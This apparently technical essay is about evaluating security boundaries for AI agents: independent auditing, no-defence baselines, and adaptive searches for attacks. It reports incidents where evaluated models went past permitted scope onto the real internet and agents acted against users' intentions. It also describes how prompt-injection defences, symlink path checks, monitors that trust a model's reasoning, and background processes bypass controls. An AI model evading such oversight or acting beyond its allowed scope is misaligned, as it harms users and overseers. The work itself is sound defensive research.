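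The review's first scan relied on an automated search by an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, so the fault had gone unnoticed for about half a year. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case of similar severity. Anthropic found the fourth incident before METR had examined anything, because it had to gather the records for an outsider.

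Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, on the grounds that the models had believed they were in a simulation. It now writes that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. When its researchers edited the malicious package transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's newer monitors is a separate program, but its evidence is the written reasoning of the model it monitors. It would have missed this incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

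In its own tests that July, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access, and some of them went beyond the permitted scope. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. The comparison isn't quite fair to Irregular, since the institute knew the connection was open and had good reason to watch it. But a record of network traffic shows what data was transferred, regardless of what anyone believes about the configuration.

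### Independence against access

Outsiders are more independent but know less about the system. They may lack the source code, the logs or permission to attack the live system, and they are usually short of time. Irregular gives 48 to 72 hours as the typical turnaround for an evaluation that may involve thousands of simulations. The attacker in the boundary claim has read the code and gets 1,000 runs, so if a firm with two days and no source code fails to get through the gate, that is weak evidence that this attacker would fail too.

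Some claims can be tested with hardly any access. A check from outside can show whether a server has open network ports, and Ramos Silva and Burke report one for their drone server. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, on the risk that AI agents inside a company might act against it, required much more than access to public products. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information, and that the report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

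Access on this scale comes with conditions. According to METR's summary, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. This protects the verdict, but readers still cannot judge how much the withheld evidence would have mattered. METR handled a related difficulty well in its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining how it had worked and what had changed between the two versions, so readers can see whether its opinion softened after contact with the company.

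One proposal is to embed third-party evaluators in the company whose systems they test. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could read the code, watch a test as it runs and ask an engineer why a setting was chosen. In the Irregular case, it might have been enough to ask an engineer, "How do you know that the internet is off?"

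Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the four incidents gives METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets it talk to Anthropic employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The agreement runs initially for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it, though Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR thinks necessary. These terms are generous for an investigation, but the agreement covers known incidents and falls well short of a permanent place inside the company, so it should not be counted as fulfilling the September commitment. On the public evidence, both companies have yet to carry out most of what they committed to.

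They are also promises that a company can take back. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that most initiatives for managing AI risks remain voluntary. An evaluator who depends on the company for a desk, a login and next year's contract has something to lose by writing a harsh report. Years of working alongside the designers may also teach the evaluator to share their assumptions, so the access that improves the attacks can gradually lead the evaluator to make the same mistakes as the designers. Replacing the evaluator from time to time would help with this, though some accumulated knowledge would be lost.

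### Who tests the tester?

If a designer's word isn't enough and an outside firm can also be wrong, then presumably someone should check the firm, and someone else should check that person's work. The objection is that this chain either never ends or ends with someone everyone has to trust, in which case they might as well have trusted the designer.

Each additional checker of the same kind adds less. The designer and tester described earlier together miss 5 percent of the ways through the gate. Those are the hardest to find, so a third checker with the same methods might miss four fifths of them, reducing the total only to 4 percent. A different kind of check may add a lot more, such as a network monitor when everyone so far has been reading transcripts.

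Popper faced the same regress in the theory of science, since scientists check observations against other observations, with no natural end. He answered that they stop, for the time being, at basic statements they agree to accept. Where they stop is a decision, but not an arbitrary one, because these statements are easy to check and anyone who doubts one can resume testing from there.

Irregular's account of the incidents gives outsiders little they can check. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the firm gave no total number of incidents. Irregular traced the problem to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic had described three. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that the post did not give dates, name who was responsible for the repairs, or set criteria by which outsiders could verify the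 improvements. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. Irregular has since set up an internal team to challenge its own assumptions, but outsiders cannot tell whether that team is any good. Anthropic, by contrast, released the transcript of the malicious package so that others could repeat the analysis rather than take the company's word, at least for that incident.

For the gate, the developer could place a computer outside the agent's environment, leave it off the list of permitted hosts and record whatever reaches it. If the company's source code turns up there during a test, the chain of checks can stop, because anyone can inspect the file without having to trust the tester. If nothing turns up, the developer still has to check whether the recorder was working and whether the data could have gone somewhere else. Sending a harmless file from an unrestricted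 machine tests the recorder in a minute. Checking for other destinations requires a monitor on the whole connection, run by someone not involved with the gate, with published settings that others can check.

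## Comparing the boundary with a system under equivalent attack

A reliable monitor can show that no source code left the agent's machine during a test, but not that the gate stopped it. The agent may have ignored the hostile page, or the page's instructions may have relied on a command that doesn't exist. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to know what the same attacker would have achieved without the gate.

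An attack-equivalent baseline is a comparison system that differs from the tested system only in the boundary under test and faces an attacker with the same goal, knowledge, access and budget. For the coding agent, the baseline has the same model, tools and bug to fix, but no gate. The term is not established. *0%, 45%, or 99%* uses "matched no-defense baselines", and *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes open controls.

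"Baseline" can also mean a system under a weaker attack. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) uses it for three conditions in which the forged instruction either lacks its claim to authority or is absent. Alpay and Alpay similarly pair each attack with a harmless text and subtract the violations that also occur with that text. These controls show whether the attack caused a forbidden effect, whereas a baseline under an equivalent attack shows whether the boundary prevented one.

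### Two hundred runs with and without the gate

Suppose an outside tester writes 200 hostile pages, and the agent reads each once with the gate on. No breach occurs. The tester then switches the gate off on a spare machine, runs the same pages again and finds that 40 of them cause a forbidden write or transfer.

The other 160 pages caused no breach even without the gate, so a gate that passed every command would have produced the same clean results on them. At most 40 runs therefore provide evidence about the gate, and zero breaches in 40 runs is much weaker evidence than zero in 200. If none of the 200 pages had caused a breach with the gate off, the test would have provided no evidence that the gate works.

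The number 40 also depends on chance, because the agent may react differently when it reads the same page again. Perhaps 40 pages always succeed without the gate and 160 never do, or perhaps 80 succeed half the time and 120 never do. A single pass would give about 40 breaches either way. But in the second case, only about 20 of the 40 pages that succeeded with the gate off would also have succeeded in the earlier pass, and about 20 others would have taken their place. The limit of 40 is then only an estimate, and the tester can't say which pages the gate stopped. Running every page ten times in each condition would distinguish these cases, since without the gate a page that always succeeds would do so all ten times, and one that succeeds half the time would do so about five times.

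*0%, 45%, or 99%* found such variation between identical reruns. Across ten pairs, between 0 and 28 of every 100 individual verdicts changed, although the overall attack success rate never moved by more than 7 points. Some of the variation came from the judge. One model gave exactly the same answers both times, yet 3 to 7 verdicts on them changed.

Kravchenko and colleagues' evaluation of APPA is a published example of the same comparison. APPA is a gate that tracks the trustworthiness and confidentiality of the material in an agent's context and checks each tool call against that record. Kravchenko and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in 600 runs with APPA on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office workflows. In the open controls, which ran without enforcement, 30.0 to 39.5 percent of attacks succeeded. At those rates, 180 to 237 of the 600 attacks would have succeeded without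 APPA, so it had many attacks to stop. However, the 600 runs repeat the same 20 workflows, so they are not independent tests.

On a second benchmark, AgentThreatBench, APPA had no recorded successful attacks in 720 runs, while attacks on the controls succeeded in 40.0 to 69.2 percent of runs. The control figures come from runs with a prompt that encouraged the model to follow embedded instructions, and only 360 of the 720 APPA runs used that prompt. With the ordinary prompt, attacks on two rival defences also succeeded in at most 3.3 percent of runs, so the ordinary-prompt runs do little to distinguish APPA from those defences.

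Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, partly because current models resisted its attacks without any defence. If the attack success rate is already zero without a gate, adding one cannot lower it.

### The same attacks or the same effort

In the most controlled comparison, the tester records the commands an agent proposes and submits the same list to two gates, so the agent's random behaviour cannot affect the result. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, did this with teams of agents that each held a fragment of a protected record. Another agent joined the fragments and proposed to send the result to a forbidden destination. Of 480 forbidden transfers, 413 went through when the review examined each message separately, and none did when it examined the messages together. The proposals and the policy were the same in both cases, so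 the difference must come from what the review covered.

Leong compared two checks on file deletions in a similar way. In 34 attempts, the path appeared to lie inside the permitted directory but led out of it through a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location. A check that looked only at the text of the path allowed all 34, while a check that followed the link refused them all. Leong notes that this was a replay of fixed outputs, not a live rerun. In a live run, the agent continues from the result of an allowed command but may try something else after a refusal. A replay therefore compares the verdicts of the two checks, but not what would happen over a whole run.

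The 200-page test replays the attacker's inputs instead, and lets the agent act freely in both conditions. It shows how the gate affects these particular pages over complete runs, but the result depends on whether the pages were written to evade the gate. Pages written to attack an agent without a gate aren't designed to evade one, so the gate will look stronger than it would against the attacker in the boundary claim, who has the gate's source code. Pages written to evade the gate may be weak attacks when it is absent, which would make the baseline too low.

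An equal-effort comparison gives the attacker 1,000 runs against the agent with the gate and 1,000 against the agent without it, and lets the attacker rewrite the pages in response to each system. This is the closest test of the boundary claim, and it measures how much harder the gate makes the attacker's job. But the tester can no longer compare the two systems page by page, because the pages may differ, and the result depends heavily on the attacker's skill.

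In Leong's tests of GPT-5.5, rewording the request greatly changed its success rate. A forged override notice never got the model to delete files in 119 trials, but a polite maintenance notice in the same session succeeded in 80.7 percent of trials, and a calm request with no claim to authority succeeded in 84.0 percent. The model's own caution was the only defence, and a tester who replayed only the forged notice would have concluded that this defence was enough.

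### Attacks that never reach the gate

An attack reaches the boundary if the agent attempts an action that the boundary is meant to stop. If the agent ignores the page containing the attack or misunderstands its instructions, the attack never reaches the boundary.

Leong built an external gate with two parts. One admits a record to the agent's memory only if it has a valid cryptographic signature, and the other allows a deletion only with a token that covers the directory concerned. A set of 473 attacks exposed one flaw in the gate, which Leong has repaired. Only 33 of the attacks tested the gate, and one got past it, a rate of 3 percent. The other 440 never reached the gate, and the software was written to record them as "not bypassed". Including them would lower the rate to 0.2 percent, but Leong states that they are not tests of the gate.

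In Leong's main sandbox test, no agent deleted a file outside the directory that its token covered in any of the 1,350 runs. However, 750 of those runs ended at the signature check before the model had seen anything, so they did not test the directory check. The evidence for the directory check comes from the other 600 runs, in which it refused all 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted area.

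Whether an attack reaches the gate also depends on the model. In an earlier test, Leong showed a forged record to four models. Three attempted the forbidden deletion in at least 99.4 percent of runs, but Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. The gate refused every attempt, so none of the models made an unauthorised deletion. Leong calls the Haiku result uninformative because the gate had nothing to refuse.

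A run can also miss the gate because the forbidden action took another route, in which case a quiet log hides a breach. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. Their software compares a control's own records with what the operating-system kernel observed, and sorts every action in a test workload into one of three classes:

- *Checked:* the action passed through the control.
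- *Bypassed:* the action took effect without passing through the control.
- *Prevented:* something other than the control's policy, such as a network filter, blocked the action.

According to Toyoda and colleagues, five of the 15 paths bypass every type of control they considered except one in the kernel. One of these paths is a background process that keeps running after the command that started it finishes. Their test workload used only four of the 15 paths, so most of these conclusions come from analyzing the designs rather than from measurement.

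For the coding agent, the tester should record the proposed commands on a separate machine and compare them with the gate's log and with the changes on disk. The number of runs that reach the gate may differ from the number of breaches without it. If 55 runs send the gate a forbidden command but only 40 breaches occur with the gate off, something else, perhaps ordinary file permissions, probably stops the other 15.

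### What stopped the attack

An attack may reach the gate but fail for a reason other than the gate. *0%, 45%, or 99%* examines this problem for guardrails, which are filters that decide whether a request reaches a language model. The model can also refuse a harmful request on its own, and in published safety figures, both kinds of refusal usually count as the guardrail's success.

Separating them turned out to be easy. When the guardrail blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message and the model never receives the request, so the experimenters could count blocks by looking for that exact message. A judge model then counted refusals among the remaining answers. They placed one text-only guardrail, WildGuard, in front of two models and sent 100 harmful requests in each test condition. Only the text that the guardrail received differed between the settings:

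| What the guardrail read | Guardrail blocks | Model's own refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can create the 0 percent setting by moving the request into an image. The 99 percent setting cannot occur in real use, because a request that reached the guardrail in plain form would not be disguised. But it can easily occur in a test. One widely used benchmark stores the plain and disguised requests side by side in each record without marking which is which.

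The share shows only who refused, so measuring how much harm the guardrail prevented requires a comparison with the undefended system. When the guardrail read the disguised requests as sent, attack success was 9 to 20 points lower than without it. When it read the plain requests, attack success appeared to be 38 to 59 points lower. In one condition the guardrail blocked 28 requests, but attack success fell only from 57 to 48 percent, which suggests that most of the blocked requests would have failed anyway.

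A cautious model can hide the difference between a useful guardrail and a useless one by refusing attacks that the guardrail misses. When the request was in an image and the model was the cautious InternVL3-8B, a judge counted 100 refusals out of 100 with a guardrail that could read images and 91 with one that could not. The image-reading guardrail made 99 of the 100 refusals itself, but the text-only guardrail made none of the 91, so those all came from the model. Against the less cautious Pixtral-12B, 60 percent of the same attacks succeeded without a defence. The image-reading guardrail cut this to 2 percent, while two text-only ones left it at 59 and 61 percent. Testing the gate with a model that readily obeys hostile pages will therefore reveal more than testing it with a cautious one.

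To determine what causes an improvement, Alpay and Alpay use software that records, before the model answers, whether its input still contains the forbidden text. If violations fall while the text is still there, the improvement depends on how the model behaves, and a different model may not show it.

### Differences unrelated to security

The two conditions may also differ in ways the tester didn't intend. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) uses the term "content-free state" for details of a run that carry no information about the agent, the attack or the defence. One of its examples is the hash seed, a random number that Python picks at startup and that can change the order in which it lists the items in a set.

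Agent Security Bench is a benchmark with 400 attack cases. In each case, the agent has two ordinary tools and one that serves the attacker, and the seed determines whether the attacker's tool comes first or last in the list. With Llama-3.1-8B, changing the seed altered up to 17 percent of the verdicts, while repeating a run with the same seed altered none. The overall attack success rate varied by only 5 percentage points across five seeds because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

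Putting the tools in a fixed order made the runs agree, but the choice of order still affected the result. Alphabetical order gave 193 successful attacks, and reverse alphabetical order gave 118. Every attacker tool in the benchmark has a name that begins with a capital letter, and the sorting rule puts capitals first, so alphabetical order listed the attacker tools before any tool with a lowercase name.

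Differences of this size can swamp the effect of a defence. Bounite and Iklassov tested a "sandwich" defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result. It lowered attack success by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another. They attribute an effect to a defence only if it exceeds a worst-case margin at both seeds. To get the margin, they add up the verdicts that change with the seed in each condition. Here 59 of 400 changed without the defence and 44 of 400 with it:

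(59 + 44) / 400 = 25.8 percentage points

Each changed verdict moves a success rate by one case, so an effect larger than the margin would keep its sign even if every change worked against it. The sandwich defence fell far short of passing this test, but the test is strict enough to reject real effects.

A more sensitive design uses the same random tool order in both conditions and repeats the comparison with several orders. With eight new orders, the sandwich defence lowered attack success every time, by 4.8 points on average. If the defence had no effect, all eight differences would have the same sign with probability 2/2⁸, or about 0.8 percent. Bounite and Iklassov report 1.6 percent after correcting for testing two agents. The defence probably does help this model, but only slightly.

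A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Leong sent the same kind of prompt to GPT-4.1, which carried out the attack in 1 of 126 trials on one version of the provider's system and 16 of 74 on another. If all the runs with the gate had gone to the first version and all the runs without it to the second, the gate would have appeared to cause the difference. For the 200-page test, it is safest to alternate runs with and without the gate on the same day, and to record the model version where the provider reveals it.

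An attack can also fail because the run crashed. Agent Security Bench has only two verdicts, success and failure, so it counts a crashed run as a failed attack. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the model server rejected all 400 requests, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0 percent. In another comparison, they tested a defence that puts markers around the user's task on the model Mistral-Nemo-12B, and the server rejected up to 71 of the defended requests. With those rejections counted as failed attacks, the defence seemed to have almost no effect, with 30.0 percent attack success against 30.5 percent without it. Among the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the defence raised attack success from 30.3 to 35.6 percent. Bounite and Iklassov recommend a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs that measured nothing.

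### A permitted twin for each forbidden action

A gate that blocks everything looks perfect next to an undefended agent, so this comparison needs permitted actions, as the drone suite did. The test pairs each forbidden action with the most similar action that the rules allow and the task requires. If a hostile page contains an instruction to change a file in the home directory, the paired action is the same change to a file under /work. If the forbidden action is a transfer to an unlisted host, the paired action is a transfer to the company's code server.

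Zhang and colleagues build this into the score. Let *D* be 1 if the forbidden action takes place and 0 otherwise, and let *A* be 1 if the required permitted action is completed and 0 otherwise. The score for each pair is:

C = (1 − D) × A

The pair counts as a success only if the system stops the forbidden action and completes the permitted one. A gate that blocks everything (D = 0, A = 0) scores 0, as does one that allows everything (D = 1).

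Zhang and colleagues found that a review based only on the type of content usually withheld the forbidden value but never got a pair right, because it could not distinguish two similar values with different permissions. When the review also identified the specific item, and code enforced the decision, it got about 99 percent of pairs right. When they compared separate and joint review, both allowed the permitted transfers in 459 of 480 cases, so the joint review did not achieve its perfect record by blocking more of them.

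Other defences achieved their safety figures by blocking legitimate requests as well as attacks. In one of Leong's experiments, full enforcement cut attack success from 18.5 percent to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate privileged request that came from a user or a tool. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, the configuration with the best safety figure on Google's Gemini models refused 74 to 100 percent of comparable harmless requests.

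A defence may also discourage an agent from acting at all. Bounite and Iklassov tested a warning in the prompt that stopped 110 attacks on Mistral-Nemo-12B. In 76 of those cases, or 69 percent, the agent made no tool call. The warning had some selective effect, since attack success also fell from 32.8 to 11.9 percent in cases where the agent still acted. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of ordinary tasks completed dropped from 50.5 to 17.0 percent.

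Kravchenko and colleagues measured both task completion and attack success. On Bench-Corp, agents with APPA completed 88 to 90 percent of their tasks, close to the 90.0 to 92.5 percent completed by the open controls. When they removed the part of APPA that tells an agent how it could make a refused action acceptable, one model completed only 35.0 percent of its tasks. Attack success stayed at zero, so measuring attacks alone would not have shown any difference between the two versions.

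Permitted actions also show whether the test equipment works. In Leong's sandbox, Claude Sonnet 5 carried out only 25 of 50 legitimate deletions, mainly because a length limit cut off many of its answers. With a higher limit, it completed 49. The original limit had also made some attacks fail. In another experiment, Leong's software suppressed tool calls even for deletions that the user had explicitly authorised, so an attack rate near zero would have been uninformative. If the coding agent can't change a file under /work during the test, its failure to change one elsewhere isn't evidence that the gate works.

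### Objections to the comparison

Almost any gate looks good compared with no gate, so the undefended baseline shows only that the attacks work and that the gate makes a difference. If the developer already relies on file permissions, or could use a gate that needs fewer resources, the tester should include those as additional comparisons.

The system used for comparison needs to be a serious alternative. Kravchenko and colleagues compared APPA with two configurations of FIDES, an existing defence that also tracks the flow of information, and wrote the policies for both themselves. On Bench-Corp, attacks on these configurations succeeded in 26 to 35 percent of runs, hardly less often than on the open controls. They acknowledge that the FIDES policies did not express several of the benchmark's rules, such as which exact recipient may receive a document. Outperforming these configurations therefore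 shows little more than outperforming an undefended agent would. Leong's two path checks make a more useful comparison because they do the same job and differ only in whether they follow links.

Another fair objection is that removing a boundary also removes its side effects. A gate delays commands and sends the agent refusal messages, and the agent may change its plan in response to them. In one of Leong's experiments, the defence replaced hostile text with a notice that verification had failed, so the two conditions differed in both the missing text and the added notice.

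For the coding agent, most of this problem disappears if the tester leaves the gate running but sets it to record its verdicts and let every command through. The delays and prompts are then the same in both conditions until the first refusal. Jing's run without enforcement worked this way. Whatever the agent does after a refusal, including abandoning the developer's task, is part of the gate's effect and belongs in the result.

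The tester has to run the comparison on a sealed machine, because real breaches will occur when the gate lets everything through. But the seal may block the same transfers that the gate should block. The baseline would then show no breaches, and the tester could not tell whether the gate prevents any. The tester can avoid this by placing a dummy unlisted host inside the sealed network in both conditions and counting every transfer to it as a breach.

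## Searching for a counterexample

The outside tester in the previous comparison wrote all 200 hostile pages before the first run. If page 17 had nearly got a forbidden command past the gate, the tester would still have gone on to page 18, whereas a real attacker would have used the result to write a better version of page 17.

An adversarial search is a procedure that uses feedback from earlier attempts to look for a breach. For the gate it has five steps:

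1. *Propose.* The searcher, who may be a person or a program, writes a page.
2. *Run.* The agent reads the page with the gate on.
3. *Read the feedback.* The searcher looks at which commands the agent proposed, which ones the gate blocked and what changed on disk.
4. *Revise.* The searcher keeps the most promising pages and changes them.
5. *Stop.* The search ends at a breach or when the budget runs out, for example after 1,000 runs.

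A test with a fixed list consists of step 2 alone, often with attacks developed against another system. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) saved 62 input sequences that had each succeeded against one of three language models, and replayed them against all three. The replays succeeded 67.2 percent of the time against the original model, but only 11.8 percent against the other two. A system may therefore pass a test with an old list only because the attacks were developed against a different system.

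### Measuring the distance to a breach

Control engineers call a precise version of this search falsification. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition between falsification tools. In one task, a simulated car with an automatic gearbox must stay below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds. Each tool can vary the throttle and brake over time, within fixed ranges, and searches for a combination that breaks this requirement.

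The tools typically compute a robustness value, a number that says how far a run was from violating the requirement. If v(t) is the speed at time t, the robustness of a run is:

ρ = min over the first 20 seconds of (120 − v(t))

A run with a top speed of 95 has a robustness of 25, and one that reaches 121 has a robustness of −1. The search minimizes ρ and stops when it falls below zero. For a requirement that something must happen at some point, the tool takes the maximum over time instead of the minimum. For two requirements joined by "and", it takes the smaller value. Taking the smaller value works badly if the units differ. A car that is 20 below its speed limit and 300 revolutions per minute below an engine limit of 4,750 has a robustness of 20, although it is proportionally much closer to the engine limit.

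The same method works for some security rules. Suppose the developer adds a rule to the gate that no more than 10 MB may leave the machine in any minute, even to listed hosts. This limits how fast the agent could upload source code to the package registry. The robustness of a run is:

ρ = min over all minutes of (10 − MB sent in that minute)

A search might go as follows:

| Run | Change to the page | Most data sent in one minute | Robustness |
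|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (starting page) | 3 MB | 7 |
| 2 | Asks for a longer error report | 5 MB | 5 |
| 3 | Asks for the report in small parts | 4 MB | 6 |
| 4 | Asks for two uploads at once | 8.5 MB | 1.5 |
| 5 | Asks for a third upload at the same time | 11 MB | −1 |

Run 3 was further from a breach than run 2, so the searcher returned to the page from run 2 and changed something else. Run 5 was a breach. This gate counts an upload only once it has finished, so it approved the third while the first two were still under way. With only "no breach" as feedback, the searcher would not have known that run 4 was closer than run 3.

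A correct gate would have blocked the third upload, and the search would have stalled at or just above zero. A small positive value therefore doesn't indicate a weakness here, because the rule lets the agent use its whole allowance. The result also depends on what counts as a minute. If an agent sends 9 MB just before 14:03 and another 9 MB just after, the robustness is 1 when the tester counts by clock minute. But if the rule covers any 60-second period, the robustness is −8, and a search that counts by clock minute would miss the breach.

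Engineers have found ways to help a search that gets stuck or takes too long. The team behind one tool in the competition, ATheNA, reverse-engineered each simulated machine and wrote an additional score to steer the search towards promising inputs. Another tool, ARIsTEO, searches a faster approximation of the simulation and then checks each counterexample on the original. Something similar might suit the coding agent, because 1,000 one-hour runs would take six weeks one after another. The tester could try pages on a smaller, faster model and save the full runs for the best ones.

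### When every failure looks the same

The rule against writing outside /work has no such scale. A file in the home directory has either changed or not, and a thousand failed pages all get the same score. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that a search with a yes-or-no score becomes little better than random guessing.

Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, tested two gates meant to stop planted instructions from making a model accept a false claim. When the instructions had tell-tale marks such as brackets, the model accepted the claim in 0.0 percent of its turns. When they restated the claim as an accepted fact, without the marks, the model accepted it in 49.5 percent of turns with one gate and 47.7 percent with the other, compared with 48.6 percent without any gate. This was an exploratory test on one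 model, with 20 sessions per condition. Still, the first result did not show that the gates would fail on the restated claim, and a searcher who saw only "blocked" could not have told whether they were getting closer to an attack that worked.

Searchers therefore need a substitute score. Nasr and colleagues had a second language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10, and also let the searcher read the victim's output. For the gate, a tester could award one point if the agent mentions the hostile instruction, two if it proposes the forbidden command and three if the gate lets the command through. This score rewards progress through the stages of an attack, but it doesn't measure how close a blocked command came to passing.

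Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *JevBreak*, studied models that pick one answer from a fixed menu and report a probability for each. Some models report only two decimal places, so the probability of the attacker's target answer often shows as 0.00, whatever the attacker tries. In those cases, their search used an indirect sign of progress until the probability rose enough to show. The search got the model to pick the target, a wrong answer, in 31.6 to 99.4 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with an average of 6.3 to 33.1 percent for fixed attack texts. Better feedback explains only part of this gain, because the search also used tailored text and more attempts. Birur and colleagues say that separating these causes would require a search with the same budget that uses only the model's answer, without the probabilities.

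A search can also raise a substitute score without finding a real attack. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model was supposed to make the victim produce a certain phrase. It learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised its score because language models tend to echo repeated text. This revealed nothing about the defence. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, and Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

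### Defences that blinded the search

Researchers in image recognition had already learned that a search can fail for lack of feedback. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers usually find one by computing the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and then changing the pixels to increase that error.

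Some defences made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways this happens. The defence may include a step that has no correct gradient, add randomness that changes the gradient each time, or run a network so many times in a row that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large. Standard attacks then failed, so these defences looked robust.

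Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described the problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They developed an attack for each of the three types and got past seven of nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2019, Carlini and other researchers published guidelines for evaluating such defences. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke another series of published defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

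### Twelve defences that looked secure

Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, found that tests of language model defences were repeating these mistakes. Designers tested their defences on fixed sets of old attacks, or with general-purpose search programs not adapted to the defence. Some had also trained the defence on attacks much like those in the test.

The team took 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model. For each defence they chose the methods they thought most likely to work:

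- following gradients, as in image recognition
- training a language model to write better attacks by rewarding the ones that score well
- an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts
- a competition with over 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes

Most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. The evolutionary search ran on 80 cases from the AgentDojo benchmark, with at most 800 queries per case. The table compares it with a fixed attack text that comes with the benchmark, on two of the models:

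| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
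| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any of the seven defences could have received a perfect score there. The search succeeded in three quarters of the undefended cases.

Some of the defences may still have helped a little. With Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini fell from 75 to 47 percent. But Nasr and colleagues ran only one search per case and report that results vary a lot between runs. They also expect a larger budget to raise the GPT-5 Mini figures.

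As a group, people did better than the search program. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the program succeeded in 69 percent. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of them could try a scenario and the program had one attempt. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the program did better than the other two.

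Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the chosen attacks could not have worked against them. Such systems can do fewer kinds of tasks. The gate in the running example also differs from the 12 defences tested, since it checks commands and not text. Its designer can't conclude from this study that the gate will fail, but a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list is weak evidence that it is secure.

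### What feedback adds

A search could do better than a fixed list simply by making more attempts. Jain and colleagues tested this. In their main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked and defended in every combination across 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or grading a supplier. Each of the 945 contests allowed up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see the defender's earlier answers, while the defender started afresh each round.

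The attacker's success rates against the three defenders were 0, 0 and 1.0 percent after one round. After 15 rounds they were 7.9, 9.5 and 16.8 percent, and still rising. In three scenarios, Jain and colleagues then hid the earlier attempts and answers from the attacker. It succeeded in none of 36 contests, compared with 13 of 36 when it could see them. The attacker had 15 attempts in both versions, so the difference in these scenarios came from the feedback.

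In another experiment on three scenarios, the success rate fell from 57.4 to 31.5 percent when the defender could remember the earlier rounds. A tester should therefore match the defender's memory to the threat model. For the gate, that means starting a new agent session for each page, because an attacker can show different pages to different sessions.

Different searchers also find different breaches. Against GPT-5.4, the best single attacker found 16 distinct successful inputs, and all three together found 30. Across the three defenders, pooling the attackers gave 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successes as the best attacker alone, but took three times as many contests. Jain and colleagues did not test the best attacker with three times the budget, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from diversity. It still seems wise to spend part of the budget on a second searcher that searches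 differently.

Feedback is especially useful to a searcher who also knows the defence's rules. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, studied agents that keep notes on their own work. An attacker plants a false note implying that the agent has already done a required safety check, so the agent skips it. A filter called SENTINEL, which checks the notes for suspicious phrases, numbers and openings, stopped the original false notes in all 180 trials on each of three models.

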